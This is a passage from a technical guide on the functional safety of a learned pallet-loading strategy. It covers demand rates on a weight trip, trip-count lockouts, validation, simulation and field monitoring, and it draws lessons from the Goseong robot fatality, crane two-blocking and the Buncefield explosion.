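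One in ten is also about the most an ordinary control system can be credited with. IEC requires its risk reduction factor to be below 10 unless it meets the safety standard, and notes that the same control system may also have caused the problem. According to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, the ceiling of 10 still applies, and analysts can count no more than two such items per scenario. Cutting the theoretical maximum of 180,000 demands to nine would take a factor of 20,000, which is in the range of SIL 4, a level not used for machinery.

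The factor also depends on the layers being independent. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) accept two control loops as separate layers only if they have separate sensors, input cards, processors, output cards and final elements. By their rule, a checker that runs on the same computer as the strategy gets no credit as a separate layer.

They also insist on counting human errors around a device. Several companies found that a pressure relief valve failed on 0.1 to 2 per cent of demands, but that somebody had left a neighbouring shut-off valve closed 1 to 4 per cent of the time, even though it was tagged to stay open. A technician can most easily defeat the checker through a similar mistake, by switching it off to test the robot and forgetting to switch it on again. The cell should be unable to start in automatic mode while the checker is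 off.

### Leaving more room below the trip point

Lowering the planning cap or penalising trips during training reduces the demand rate and needs no new equipment. Neither sets a maximum rate by itself, because one batch of heavy cartons can undo the effect.

A wider margin can set a maximum if something else limits the errors. Suppose every supplier guarantees that no carton weighs more than 5 per cent above its listed weight. With the same allowances for damp wood and the scale, the listed weight G of the goods must satisfy:

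1.05 × G + 25 + 5 + 14 < 980 kg

This gives 891 kg of goods, or a planning cap of 916 kg including the wooden pallet. If every pallet is loaded to the cap, moving the same goods takes almost 7,000 more pallets a year than with a cap of 950 kg. And the guarantee fails as soon as somebody enters a 14 kg carton in the database as 12 kg. An infeed scale would be a better investment for a busy warehouse.

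The designer can also raise the trip point from 980 kg to 984 kg, but this uses up the reserve. With 1,440 pallets a year at the 950 kg cap, the change would cut the demand rate from nine a year to about three. A more accurate scale would allow the same increase without using up the reserve.

Aircraft designers have used late intervention for the same purpose. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In 1995, researchers studied how late it could act by having pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Hobbs and colleagues report the resulting criterion that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot expected that a single false recovery would lead pilots to switch the system off. Late intervention leaves the pilot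 in control for longer, but it doesn't limit how many times the pilot can dive.

### Locking the strategy out after too many trips

The remaining method is to count trips and hand the loading over to a conventional program when there are too many. Suppose the rule removes the learned strategy at the third trip in six months. If trips are independent and the strategy causes an average of m in six months, the probability of at least three is:

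1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

The probability is 0.83 at nine trips a year (m = 4.5) and 0.002 at 0.5 trips a year (m = 0.25). The table compares this rule with a more generous one.

| Trips per year | Lockout at the third trip in six months | Lockout at the tenth trip in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.08 | below 0.001 |
| 9 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| 45 | above 0.999 | 0.999 |

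The stricter rule suits a strategy that is expected to cause one trip every two years. It would repeatedly remove a strategy that causes nine a year, so if the business plan depends on such a strategy, the designer would need the higher threshold and a risk assessment that allows for more demands.

The lockout responds quickly to a large rise in the trip rate. In the earlier example, heavier cardboard raised the rate to about 110 trips a year, so the third trip would come after ten days on average. The lockout also limits clusters of trips. If one mislisted product would cause nine trips in a week, the rule removes the strategy after three. For the same reason, a strategy that averages 0.5 trips a year, but in groups of three, will be locked out every six years on average, far more often than the formula suggests.

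The six months should be a moving window, because with fixed half-years, two trips at the end of June and two at the start of July would not cause a lockout. A moving window causes more false alarms. A strategy with 0.5 independent trips a year would be locked out about once in 75 years, compared with once in 230 years for fixed half-years.

With a moving window, the strategy can cause at most three trips in any six months, and so at most six in a year, which is below the nine in the specification. The robot may have another pallet half built at the third trip, so this maximum is reliable only if an operator removes that pallet or weighs it separately.

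The counter's one serious weakness is that it counts only the overweight pallets that the scale stops. If both scales read low, the count stays at zero however many overweight pallets go into the racks, so a sudden absence of trips also deserves attention. Such a fault has to be found by comparing the scales regularly and testing them with a known load.

### Why the counter needs safety integrity

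If the lockout only serves production, an ordinary program can count the trips. But if the risk assessment relies on the maximum of six trips a year, a failed counter makes the assessment wrong. If the change of cardboard would cause 110 trips a year and the counter is supposed to hold them to six, it must reduce them by a factor of about 18, which is more than the factor of ten allowed for an ordinary control system. The counter then needs at least SIL 1, or PL b or c on the machinery scale. The same applies to the checker if the assessment relies on it to reduce trips by more than a factor of ten.

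The same applies when a person does the job. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten, or one in a hundred with exceptional care over training and alarm design. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator and whatever the operator switches as one function. If a plant claims a risk reduction factor of more than ten, the whole function counts as a safety instrumented system. The plant can therefore claim a factor of ten at most for an instruction to "call the engineer after three trips".

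In practice, people may not report every challenge to a limit. Bridges and colleagues regard any challenge to the last one or two protective layers as a near miss that people should report and investigate. They would expect 20 to 100 such reports for every actual loss, but put the industry's ratio at about two. An operator who has cleared an overweight pallet in two minutes has little reason to fill in a form, so the machine should count challenges automatically.

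The best place for the counter is the safety controller, which already reads both scales and stops the conveyor. If the count were kept on the strategy's computer, a crash or an update could erase it. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains that when a monitor sits inside the boundary of the function it watches, the designer must either hold both to the same level, which defeats the purpose, or pay to raise the complex function to the monitor's level.

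That level depends on the consequences of a failure. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues say in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor, the switch and the fallback must have the assurance level that the complex function's task would require. In an aircraft, the fallback may be all that prevents a crash. In the pallet cell, a failed counter can harm someone only if the strategy also gets worse and the weight function also fails, so the counter can have a lower level than the PL d of the scales.

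Nagarajan and colleagues require the fallback program to work safely everywhere the complex function operates. If the warehouse starts selling drums and only the learned strategy can stack them, a lockout leaves the cell with no safe way to load them. Either a programmer extends the conventional program to handle drums, or the cell stops when they arrive.

### What the restart rule must say

Run-time assurance systems are either *unlatched*, returning control as soon as the danger has passed, or *latched*, waiting for a separate release condition. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) allows the monitor to return control to the complex function once that function's behaviour has become acceptable. Sensors can establish that the danger has passed for an aircraft heading away from the ground. They cannot do so for a learned loading strategy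 that is no longer loading pallets, because even an uneventful month under the conventional program is no evidence about how the learned strategy would behave.

The lockout should therefore be latched, with a release by a person who has found the cause, one of the conditions that Hobbs and colleagues describe. For the pallet cell, the restart rule needs to settle these points:

- An engineer with responsibility for the risk assessment releases the strategy, not the operator who wants to finish the shift.
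- The engineer records the cause of each trip and what has changed since. A corrected database entry may be enough, but "no fault found" is not.
- Old trips stay in the count until they are six months old. The count survives power failures and a replacement of the controller.
- A retrained strategy inherits the count. Otherwise, a company that installed a new version every month could have two trips a month, or 24 a year, without a lockout.
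- Trips under the conventional program count too. If it trips the scale during a lockout, the cell stops.

Keeping old trips in the count could leave the cell on the conventional program for months. To avoid this, the rule can allow one early restart in any six months and lock the strategy out again at the next trip. The strategy could then cause four trips in six months and eight in a year, which leaves one of the nine assumed trips for the conventional program.

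Most of this follows existing practice. IEC requires plants to record demand rates and monitor the causes of demands. It also advises them to review how changes to the ordinary control system, which would include retraining, affect the demand rate.

### Choosing among them

| Method | Main cost | Effect on output | Strongest claim about demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume every pallet is overweight | Two channels, durable contactors, frequent tests | None | At most 180,000 a year, whatever the strategy does |
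| Checker with its own scale | Infeed scale and separate controller | Almost none, or a small gain | None while the checker works and errors stay within the allowances |
| Wider margin or training penalty | Very little equipment | Up to about 4% more pallets with a 916 kg cap | A lower expected rate, with no maximum unless something limits the weight errors |
| Lockout with one early restart | Counter, fallback program, investigations | About 9% less goods per hour during a lockout | At most eight a year from the strategy while the scales and counter work |

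The 9 per cent figure applies if the goods weigh 600 kg per cubic metre, the conventional program fills 70 per cent of the space and the learned strategy reaches the 950 kg cap.

The checker and the lockout work particularly well together. An ordinary checker might fail once a year and let the strategy overload one pallet after another, but the lockout would stop this after three trips. A sensible design for the pallet cell would use the every-pallet assumption to choose the hardware and put the lockout in the safety controller. The lockout would then limit how many overweight pallets a wrongly set trip point can let through before a test reveals the error, but only if some of those pallets still trip the scale. With a trip point of 1,080 kg, nearly all of them would go uncounted, so daily tests with a 985 kg load remain necessary.

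For the laser cutter, assuming a jam on every sheet would mean assuming that somebody is at the cutting table nearly all day, which could raise the Performance Level required of the guards. The designer would do better to count jams and return the machine to its original retrieval method when there are too many.

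## Verifying the safety function and the assumed demand rate

The risk assessment for the pallet cell makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the weight function stops every pallet that the scales register at 980 kg or more. A tester can check this in a few days with some test loads and deliberate faults, because the scales respond only to weight. The second is that the learned strategy causes no more than nine demands a year. The number of demands depends on thousands of different orders and on rare errors in carton weights, so the evidence takes months or years to collect and may no longer apply after someone retrains the strategy.

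### Validating the weight function

*Validation* confirms that a finished safety function meets its specification and that the specification suits the machine. In 2023, ISO moved the validation rules for machine controls almost unchanged from ISO 13849-2 into clause 10 of ISO 13849-1 to emphasise their importance, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023). The rules require a design analysis and at least a functional test, whatever the Category. The other machinery standard, IEC 62061, now specifies how independent validators must be and has added requirements for periodic tests, as the automation company Pilz reports in *Functional safety*.

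IFA (2017), the research institute of the German accident insurers, recommends that people other than the designers check a safety function, if possible. For a paper-cutting guillotine that needs PL e, it suggests staff from another department. A designer who wrote 1,080 kg into the specification by mistake would also test at 1,080 kg, and the function would pass. An independent reviewer should therefore recalculate the trip point from the rack's rating plate. Under the 2023 edition, this review of the specification comes before design starts.

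#### Loads around the trip point

A working scale can be off by up to 14 kg, so a 981 kg pallet that passes does not prove a fault. The tester therefore checks the weighing and the comparison with the 980 kg limit separately. To check the comparison, the tester replaces the load cells with a calibrator that supplies an exact signal. The conveyor must keep running when the signal represents 979 kg and stop when it represents 980 kg.

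To test the weighing, the tester sends two real loads over the scales at full belt speed, each with a weight known to within 0.5 kg. A 965 kg load can read at most 979.5 kg, so it must pass. A 995 kg load cannot read less than 980.5 kg, so it must be stopped.

Either scale can stop the conveyor, so these tests might pass even if one scale never triggered a stop. To rule this out, the tester sets one simulated reading to 970 kg and the other to 980 kg, then swaps the readings. The difference is too small to set off the disagreement alarm, so the conveyor stops only if the scale showing 980 kg triggers the stop.

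IFA also recommends testing with unusual and invalid inputs. In the pallet cell, these could include two pallets touching on the scale, a pallet pushed backwards, and a negative weight.

#### Deliberate faults

The weight function must still work after any single fault, because it belongs to Category 3. IFA recommends introducing faults deliberately where analysis is not enough or needs confirmation, and accepts a simulation where a real fault would be impractical. For the weight function, the list might be:

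| Fault | Required reaction |
|---|---|
| Cable to one scale disconnected | Conveyor stops |
| One simulated reading 40 kg below the other | Conveyor stops and the controller reports the disagreement |
| One contactor held closed, as if welded | The other contactor stops the motor and the controller refuses a restart |
| Power to the safety controller cut | Conveyor stops and does not restart until the controller has weighed the pallet again |
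| Production software sends a start command during a trip | Conveyor stays stopped |
| Reset button taped down | Conveyor does not restart |

The reset test reflects a clarification in the 2023 edition that the controller must respond to a change in the button's signal, so holding the button down has no effect. The start-command test checks that the safety function is independent of the learned strategy. The tester should repeat this test while the strategy's computer is overloaded and again while the computer is restarting.

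#### Response time and proof tests

The specification allows 1.1 seconds from the moment the pallet rests on the scale until the conveyor stands still. Verifying this takes more than one measurement. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 describes repeating such a stopping test several times and analysing the results statistically. Suppose 20 stops take 1.00 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 seconds. For 20 normally distributed measurements, the factor in the standard tables is 3.3, and adding 3.3 standard deviations to the average gives 1.07 seconds. The tester can then state with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of stops take less than 1.07 seconds.

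Proof tests check whether the safety function still works after validation. ISO notes in TR 13849-3 that they are unusual in machinery, but they matter more when the strategy rarely causes demands, because the controller can detect a welded contactor only when the contactors switch. According to DGUV, the new guidance on this kind of monitoring can limit the credit for tests that happen less than once a month and give no credit for tests that happen less than once a year. At nine demands a year, the contactors switch about every six weeks. At 0.5 demands a year, they switch every two years, and the 60 per cent diagnostic coverage in the estimate for the contactors could drop to zero.

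Daily tests with a 985 kg load solve this problem because they also switch the contactors. The controller should record both scales' readings. A reading of 979 kg would be within a scale's allowance, but the 6 kg error would be an early sign that the scale needs recalibration.

### What a formal proof adds

Tests cover a few dozen combinations of inputs. *Formal verification* uses mathematical proof or an exhaustive search to cover all of them, which is practical for a program as small as the one in the safety controller. Suppose the controller releases the conveyor on the basis of two readings in whole kilograms from 0 to 1,500 and six yes-or-no signals, such as feedback from the contactors. The number of combinations is:

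1,501² × 2⁶ ≈ 144 million

An ordinary computer can check them all in minutes. A program that remembers earlier events needs a further step, because the order of events matters too. A *model checker* explores every state the program can reach. It either confirms that a forbidden state never occurs or gives the sequence of events that leads to one. For example, it might find that pressing reset just as a pallet moves between the scales, which few testers would think to try, makes the controller use the previous pallet's weight.

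The aviation system ACAS X advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It takes its advice from a large table that an optimisation program calculated in advance. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out the conditions under which each kind of advice is safe and proved them with a theorem prover. They then compared these conditions with the advice given by the version current at the time and found conflicts. Because the conditions were much simpler than the table, the researchers could prove them without analysing how the program had calculated the table.

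Their proof relied on assumptions about how the two aircraft would move. A proof for the weight function would also rely on assumptions, namely that the readings are correct and that the contactors open when the controller signals them to. If the specification mistakenly gave the trip point as 1,080 kg, the proof would confirm that value. Testing with real loads is therefore still necessary.

### How many pallets without a demand?

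A formal proof about the safety controller shows nothing about how often the strategy sends heavy pallets. The simplest evidence for the demand rate is a long run without a trip. If each pallet independently causes a demand with probability p, the chance that n pallets in a row cause none is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The probability of seeing no demand in n pallets falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. After n pallets without a demand, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

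To show at most 0.5 demands a year among 180,000 pallets, the operator has to show a probability of at most 1 in 360,000. This takes 3 × 360,000 = 1.08 million pallets, or six years of production without a single demand. If demands do occur, the trial takes longer:

| Demands during the trial | Time to show at most 9 a year | Time to show at most 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 6 years |
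| 1 | 6 months | 9.5 years |
| 2 | 8 months | 12.6 years |
| 3 | 10 months | 15.5 years |
| 4 | 12 months | 18.3 years |

The operator has to fix the length of the trial beforehand. Otherwise it would be tempting to stop after a lucky period.

The strategy's true demand rate also has to be much lower than the rate it is supposed to demonstrate. A strategy that causes an average of 0.5 demands a year has only a 5 per cent chance of causing none in six years. To have an even chance, it would need to average about one demand in nine years. The figure of nine a year is more realistic to demonstrate. A one-year trial demonstrates it if no more than three demands occur, and a strategy that averages two a year passes such a trial 86 per cent of the time. Nine demands in a year would match the assumed rate exactly, but the upper bound on the true rate would be almost 16 a year.

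Twelve identical cells could provide data on 1.08 million pallets in six months, provided they all ran the same strategy with similar goods. But the formula assumes that the pallets are independent. If the main danger is one mislisted product that goes on sale twice a year, there will be only 12 such sales in six years, however many pallets the cell builds. Even if none of those sales causes a trip, the upper bound on the chance of trips at each sale is 22 per cent.

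#### Using the weights as well as the trips

The scales record every weight, so the operator can check the assumed demand rate without waiting for trips. Of the 1,440 pallets a year planned at the 950 kg cap, about 96 (eight a month) should read 968 kg or more. If 20 do so in the first month, either the errors are larger than assumed or the strategy is planning heavy pallets more often than assumed.

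The readings are better evidence that the assumed rate is too low than that it is correct. Eight readings above 968 kg suggest nine trips a year only if the errors remain normally distributed up to 980 kg, and a rare batch of heavy cartons would not follow that distribution.

### What simulation can add

For the pallet cell, unlike the process plants that exida describes, developers can gather evidence about the demand rate before operation starts by running the actual strategy in a simulator. If planning a pallet takes two seconds, planning 1.08 million pallets takes 25 days on one processor or six hours on a hundred.

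Machine learning often makes it hard to determine whether an output is correct. TR 5469 mentions this problem for systems trained by reinforcement learning. The problem does not affect the count of demands, because anyone can add up the simulated weights of 64 cartons and compare the total with 980 kg without knowing the best arrangement.

Choosing realistic carton weights for the simulation is difficult. If rare batches of heavy cartons cause most of the trips, a simulation without them would leave out most of the demands on the safety function, however many pallets it included.

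#### Difficult mixes of goods

A stress test concentrates on orders and conditions likely to cause trouble, such as pallets of bottled water, damp cardboard, products with no weight history, or a full buffer that leaves the strategy few options. It can reveal weaknesses that might take years to appear among ordinary orders. To turn its result into a demand rate, the developers also need to know how often each case occurs. If 2 per cent of bottled-water pallets trip the scale in the simulator and the warehouse ships 400 of them a year, they add eight demands a year, or 80 if it ships 4,000.

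#### Sampling rare events

If every pallet is planned at 925 kg, a trip requires an error of 55 kg, which happens about once in 440,000 pallets. Estimating this probability to within about 10 per cent by ordinary simulation requires around 100 trips, or 44 million pallets.

*Importance sampling* makes rare events common and then corrects for having done so. The simulator adds 0.86 kg to the average error of each of the 64 cartons, which makes the average pallet 55 kg too heavy, so about half of the pallets trip the scale. It then multiplies each trip by a weight, the probability of those errors under the real distribution divided by their probability under the shifted one. For a total error of E kg, this weight is:

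e^(−55 × E/144 + 55²/288)

Here 144 is the square of the 12 kg standard deviation. A pallet exactly 55 kg too heavy counts as 0.000027 of a trip. With this method, about 500 simulated pallets give the same precision as 44 million without it.

The saving is so large because the example has only one cause of trips and a known error distribution. If the distribution is wrong, the method gives a precise but wrong answer. Someone also has to identify the dangerous situations beforehand, which is harder when they depend on how a strategy combines certain products.

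#### What TR 5469 asks of a simulator

Clause 9.4 of TR 5469 recommends simulation for AI systems but asks developers to validate the simulator before relying on it. They should assess the risk that its simplifications cause, provide evidence that its results agree with reality, and justify which cases they test and how many. The clause lists several ways of choosing cases, including random selection, the expected pattern of use, stress tests and importance sampling. It names four attributes to assess:

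| Attribute | Question for the pallet simulator |
|---|---|
| Fitness for purpose | Does it include the products, buffer and carton weights that affect trips? |
| Capability | Can it reveal the relevant faults, such as a wrong database entry? |
| Correctness | Does the program calculate weights and positions without errors? |
| Accuracy | Does it reproduce the weights that the real scales measure? |

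To answer the last question, the developers can feed a month's actual sequence of cartons into the simulator and compare the weights of the 15,000 simulated pallets with the scale records. The simulator and the real cell should agree on the number of pallets planned at the cap and the number of readings above 968 kg. If they do not, the simulator's demand rate is not credible, even if neither had a trip that month.

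TR 5469 also recommends real tests, because they capture random effects that nobody included in the simulation. In the pallet cell, one such effect would be an operator putting a fallen carton back by hand.

### What to repeat after a change

Retraining can invalidate the evidence for the demand rate without affecting the evidence for the weight function. The tester has shown that a reading of 980 kg stops the conveyor, and this remains true for any arrangement of cartons. But the number of heavy pallets depends on the strategy and the goods, so the count from before retraining no longer applies.

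| Change | Weight function | Demand rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained strategy | Validation still applies | Repeat the simulation and start a new count |
| New products or packaging | Validation still applies if the loads stay within the specification | Measure the new weight errors and repeat the simulation |
| Trip point raised from 980 to 984 kg | Recalculate the margin and test around the new value | Recalculate |
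| Replacement scale of the same type | Calibrate it and repeat the tests with loads and faults | Still applies if the new scale is no noisier |
| Change to the safety program | Repeat the design and test steps from the point of the change | Still applies if the change does not affect when the function trips |

After a modification, IFA requires the designer to return to the stage of development at which the change was made. A change to the code means repeating the software tests and the validation, and a change to the specification means reviewing the specification first. IFA warns that a modification can activate a fault that has remained hidden for years. However, the designer does not have to retest everything inside a bought-in safety controller. The draft revision of ISO 13849-2 exempts the internal design principles of subsystems that have already passed validation, but not the settings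 that connect them to the machine.

The validation of the weight function depends on the strategy only because the specification assumes no more than nine demands a year. If a retrained strategy causes 180 a year, the scales still stop each of those pallets, but the calculation for hidden faults needs revising. The size function includes a 15 mm allowance for shifting cartons, which also depends on the strategy, so retraining requires a new test of how far the load moves when the crane accelerates.

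#### Frequent retraining

Suppose the company installs a new version of the strategy every month. Each version then builds only 15,000 pallets. Even if none of them trips the scale, the upper bound is 3/15,000 per pallet, or 36 demands a year, so no version will run long enough to demonstrate nine a year from its own record.

One remedy is to run the old and new versions on the same recorded cartons and compare their plans. If the old version planned 1,440 pallets at the cap and the new one plans 2,000, the expected number of demands rises from nine a year to more than 12, and the company can reject the new version before installing it. But TR 5469 warns that such a back-to-back test is likely to be insufficient when both versions were trained on the same data. That data may not include the product that will cause the next trips.

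A strategy that learns continuously has no fixed version to test. TR 5469 notes that such a strategy's behaviour gradually moves away from what the developers verified. A past count of demands is therefore weak evidence of the future rate, and supporting the claimed rate requires a design feature that limits demands, such as a checker with its own scale.

### Tracking demands in operation

Once the cell is running, the operator can compare the assumed demand rate with the actual one. The process industry has the most developed rules for this. IEC 61511 requires operating and maintenance procedures that cover information on demand rates and failures. According to Wolters Kluwer (2017), plants collect field data to assess how their safety systems actually perform, and should act when performance falls short. A guideline from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF adds performance indicators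 with target values and a procedure for changing test intervals as failure data accumulate.

Schneider Electric's *IEC 61511 best practice compliance* describes a fired heater whose operators had recorded five trips in five years from low fuel-gas pressure. The design of the safety system had not changed, and its devices had been regularly proof tested. But a change in the operation and maintenance of other equipment had raised the demand rate above the assumed rate, and nobody noticed the consequences until an auditor repeated the calculation. ProcessOnline's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* reports that, with one demand a year, the required level rose to SIL 3, about a hundred times more risk reduction than the system provided. The article also gives the actual rate as 0.1, which would be one demand in ten years, so the size of the gap is uncertain. This is a supplier's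 account of one plant, so it does not show how common such gaps are.

ISO 13849-1 now requires designers of machine controls to specify the demand rate, so the operator of the pallet cell has a figure to compare with the log. For each trip, the log should record:

- the planned weight and both scale readings
- the cartons on the pallet and their listed weights
- the versions of the strategy and the product database
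- the cause, once someone has found it

The operator also needs a rule for deciding when the trip count is too high to be consistent with the assumed demand rate. At nine demands a year, the average is 2.25 per quarter. Even if that rate were correct, about 8 per cent of quarters would have five or more demands, and about 3 per cent would have six or more. Six trips in a quarter are therefore a sensible reason to revise the assessment. The trip-count lockout may act sooner, depending on its threshold, but the operator still needs this comparison because the demand rate can exceed the assumed rate without reaching the lockout threshold.

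Six trips in three months give an estimated rate of 24 a year, with a 95 per cent upper bound of 47. The weight function still meets PL d. However, if faults stay hidden until a yearly proof test, 47 demands a year would result in about 0.016 missed pallets a year instead of 0.003. The engineer can compensate by testing more often or reducing the demands.

If the six pallets in the log have nothing in common, ordinary weight variation is the likely cause, and lowering the planning cap from 950 to 940 kg should reduce demands from 24 a year to about two. If all six contain the same product, the engineer should first weigh a few of those cartons and correct the database.

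## How harm can occur although the limits are in place

A pallet cell can pass all of these tests and still injure someone. A pallet may be dangerous in a way the scales and light beams don't measure. The machine may run into a limit so often that the limit's first failure causes an accident. A technician may leave a safety function disabled after a test, or an operator may bypass one that keeps stopping the line. The accidents described here happened on conventional machines, so they only partly show what a learned strategy would change.

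### A hazard that no limit measures

A 900 kg pallet that fits between the light beams can still fall over when the crane brakes. If the load behaves like one solid block, it tips when the braking rate a is high enough:

a > g × d/h

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²), h is the height of the load's centre of gravity, and d is the horizontal distance from that centre to the edge over which the load would tip. Suppose the pallet is 0.8 m wide in the direction of travel and the crane brakes at 2.5 m/s² in an emergency. All four loads in the table weigh 900 kg and have the same outline:

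| Load | d | h | Tips above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cartons at the bottom | 0.40 m | 0.9 m | 4.4 m/s² |
| Evenly loaded | 0.40 m | 1.1 m | 3.6 m/s² |
| Heavy cartons on top | 0.40 m | 1.4 m | 2.8 m/s² |
| Heavy cartons on top, 10 cm off centre | 0.30 m | 1.4 m | 2.1 m/s² |

The crane would tip the last load, although the weight and size functions both pass it. Loose cartons can slide or tip at a lower acceleration than a solid block. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, cartons slide at 2.0 m/s², and a free-standing column 40 cm wide and 1.8 m high tips at 2.2 m/s².

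A stability limit would therefore have to cover the horizontal position of the centre of gravity, its height and how well the cartons hold together. The horizontal position is the easiest to measure, because each scale already rests on four load cells. If these stand 80 cm apart and the controller reads them separately, a 900 kg load that is 10 cm off centre puts 562.5 kg on one pair and 337.5 kg on the other. Tilting the pallet by five degrees and measuring how far the centre of gravity moves sideways could give the height. The shift is about 10 cm if the centre of gravity is 1.1 m high and 12 cm if it is 1.4 m high.

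Engineers need a physical test to find out whether the cartons hold together. Tilting a pallet by 14 degrees produces the same ratio of sideways force to weight as braking at 2.5 m/s². Braking the conveyor that hard is a poor substitute because the conveyor stops from 0.3 m/s in 0.12 seconds, which may be too short to topple a stack that would fall during a long crane stop. Tilting every pallet would be slow, but engineers could test a sample after each retraining. They could also reduce the hazard by wrapping the load, braking the crane more gently or keeping people out of the aisle.

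A retrained strategy may start putting heavy cartons on top of lighter ones, as the program in the earlier packing tests did when it had no load limit. If nothing in the cell measures stability, this change places no demands on the safety functions, so the demand log would not show it and the lockout would not trigger.

#### The robot in Goseong

Limits on the pallet also don't protect a person within reach of the arm. In November 2023, a robot stacking boxes of bell peppers on a pallet killed a man at a produce centre in Goseong, South Korea. According to The Korea Times (2023), the man worked for a robotics company and was inspecting the robot's sensors. The robot apparently identified him as a box, and its arm pushed him against the conveyor belt.

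CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) quotes the police head of investigations, who described the robot as a machine that "simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets", not an advanced one powered by artificial intelligence. The police were still looking into technical defects and possible human error at the time. NBC New York reported that security footage indicated the man had moved near the robot with a box. The sensors may therefore have detected a real box in the wrong place.

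Quartz's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* mentions two other such accidents in the country. A robot killed a worker at a milk factory in 2022, and another seriously injured a worker at a car parts factory in March 2023. The car parts worker was also examining the robot when it crushed him.

The usual protection is a fence with a door that cuts the arm's power when someone opens it. If an inspector needs to see the arm move, the robot should run slowly and only while the inspector holds down an enabling switch. Neither measure requires the robot to tell a person from a box. This matters just as much for a learned vision system, which could make the same mistake for different reasons. The Goseong accident provides no evidence of how often that would happen.

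### A limit used as a routine control

An overhead crane has a limit switch that stops the hook before it hits the hoist. Under the rules of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, this switch "shall never be used as an operating control". In a letter, OSHA (2003) applied the rule to a scenario described by a crane inspector, in which an operator had several times raised the hook until the switch stopped it, and one day the switch failed and the load fell. The employer had inspected and maintained the crane as required. OSHA replied that such an operator was breaking the rule and that an overlong sling might have encouraged the habit.

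MHI's *CHM-OSHA Alliance Best Practices*, a guide from the American materials-handling industry, explains that a hook block that rises too far strikes the hoist or another part of the crane, which can damage the hoist and drop the load. Crane operators call this *two-blocking*. Normally the operator stops the hook, and the limit switch is needed only if the operator fails to, so both must fail before the block hits anything. An operator who always relies on the switch removes the first protection, so the next switch failure is enough to cause a collision.

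IMCA's *Reliance on crane limits caused crane damage and dropped objects*, a safety notice from an association of marine contractors, describes an incident in which a crane operator was stowing the hook block in the dark. He could hardly see the block, so he relied on the upper limit switch to stop it, but the switch had a technical fault. The crane pulled the end fitting of the wire into a pulley, and sheared bolt heads fell to the deck near people working below. The operator then lowered the block to silence the alarms, which could have released more loose parts. According to IMCA, people had considered the task routine and low-risk.

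Nobody was hurt in that incident, but two-blocking can be fatal. CDC's *Maintenance Supervisor Dies After the Personnel Platform He Was Working From Falls* describes a 1992 accident in Virginia in which a crane's hook block struck the boom tip and the wire rope broke, dropping the platform with the supervisor on it. He died 11 days later. WorkSafe Queensland's *Dangerous crane hoist limit incidents* describes three hook blocks that fell within three months because the hoist limits had not stopped them. Neither source attributes these accidents to routine use of the limit, so the accidents show only how serious a failed limit can be.

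#### A second switch behind the first

Crane builders solve the problem with two limit switches. *Understanding Operational And Over Travel Upper Limit Switch Requirements* describes an operational switch that counts turns of the rope drum and slows the hook, and a final switch that the hook block triggers directly. According to Justia's *Limit Switches*, California permits routine use of a limit switch only if it is designed for that use and a second switch backs it up.

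The pallet cell's planning cap and trip point form a similar pair, but the cap is a weak operational limit if the strategy uses wrong carton weights. A checker with its own infeed scale would be much closer to the crane's first switch. Choosing the scales and contactors on the assumption that every pallet is overweight corresponds to California's exception for switches designed for routine use.

A ban on routine use is harder to apply to a learned strategy than to a crane operator. The operator knows when the hook is about to hit the switch and can follow an instruction to prevent it. A strategy trained with a small penalty for trips may produce 170 demands a year because that is best for production, as in the earlier calculation, even though nobody decided to use the scale as an operating control. The specification therefore needs a number, such as nine demands a year, instead of the word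 "never".

A single missed trip is also much less likely to hurt anyone in the pallet cell than on a crane. A crane may have only one working switch to stop a rising hook before it causes the load to fall, whereas the pallet cell has two scales, and most of the pallets that trip them weigh less than the rack's 1,000 kg limit. Relying on the scales too often is still a mistake.

### A switch left disabled after a test

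On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. The tank had a level gauge with three alarms and a separate high-level switch meant to stop the filling automatically. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by Britain's major-hazard regulators, explains why neither worked.

The gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m., with its reading still below all three alarm levels. The tank kept filling, the high-level switch did not respond, and at 5:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, shortly after six. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet.

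#### How the test disabled the switch

The tank had a floating lid. If the petrol rose too high, the lid was meant to lift a weight hanging from the switch, which would set off the alarm and close the valves. To test the switch without overfilling the tank, a technician raised a lever that had the same effect, then returned it to the horizontal position.

The lever could also be moved down to test switches that detected a low level, but on Tank 912 this position disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. The installers apparently thought its only purpose was to prevent tampering, so they did not fit it. As a result, the lever could stay in the disabling position after a test or fall into it.

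The switch could therefore pass its periodic test but be out of action as soon as the technician left. The usual formula for PFDavg assumes that the channel works after every test. Suppose that after one yearly test in 50, a technician leaves both pallet scales in test mode and nobody notices for a year. This adds 0.02 to the PFDavg, about 60 times the 0.00033 calculated for failures of the two channels. At nine demands a year, the mistake would let through an average of 0.18 overweight pallets a year.

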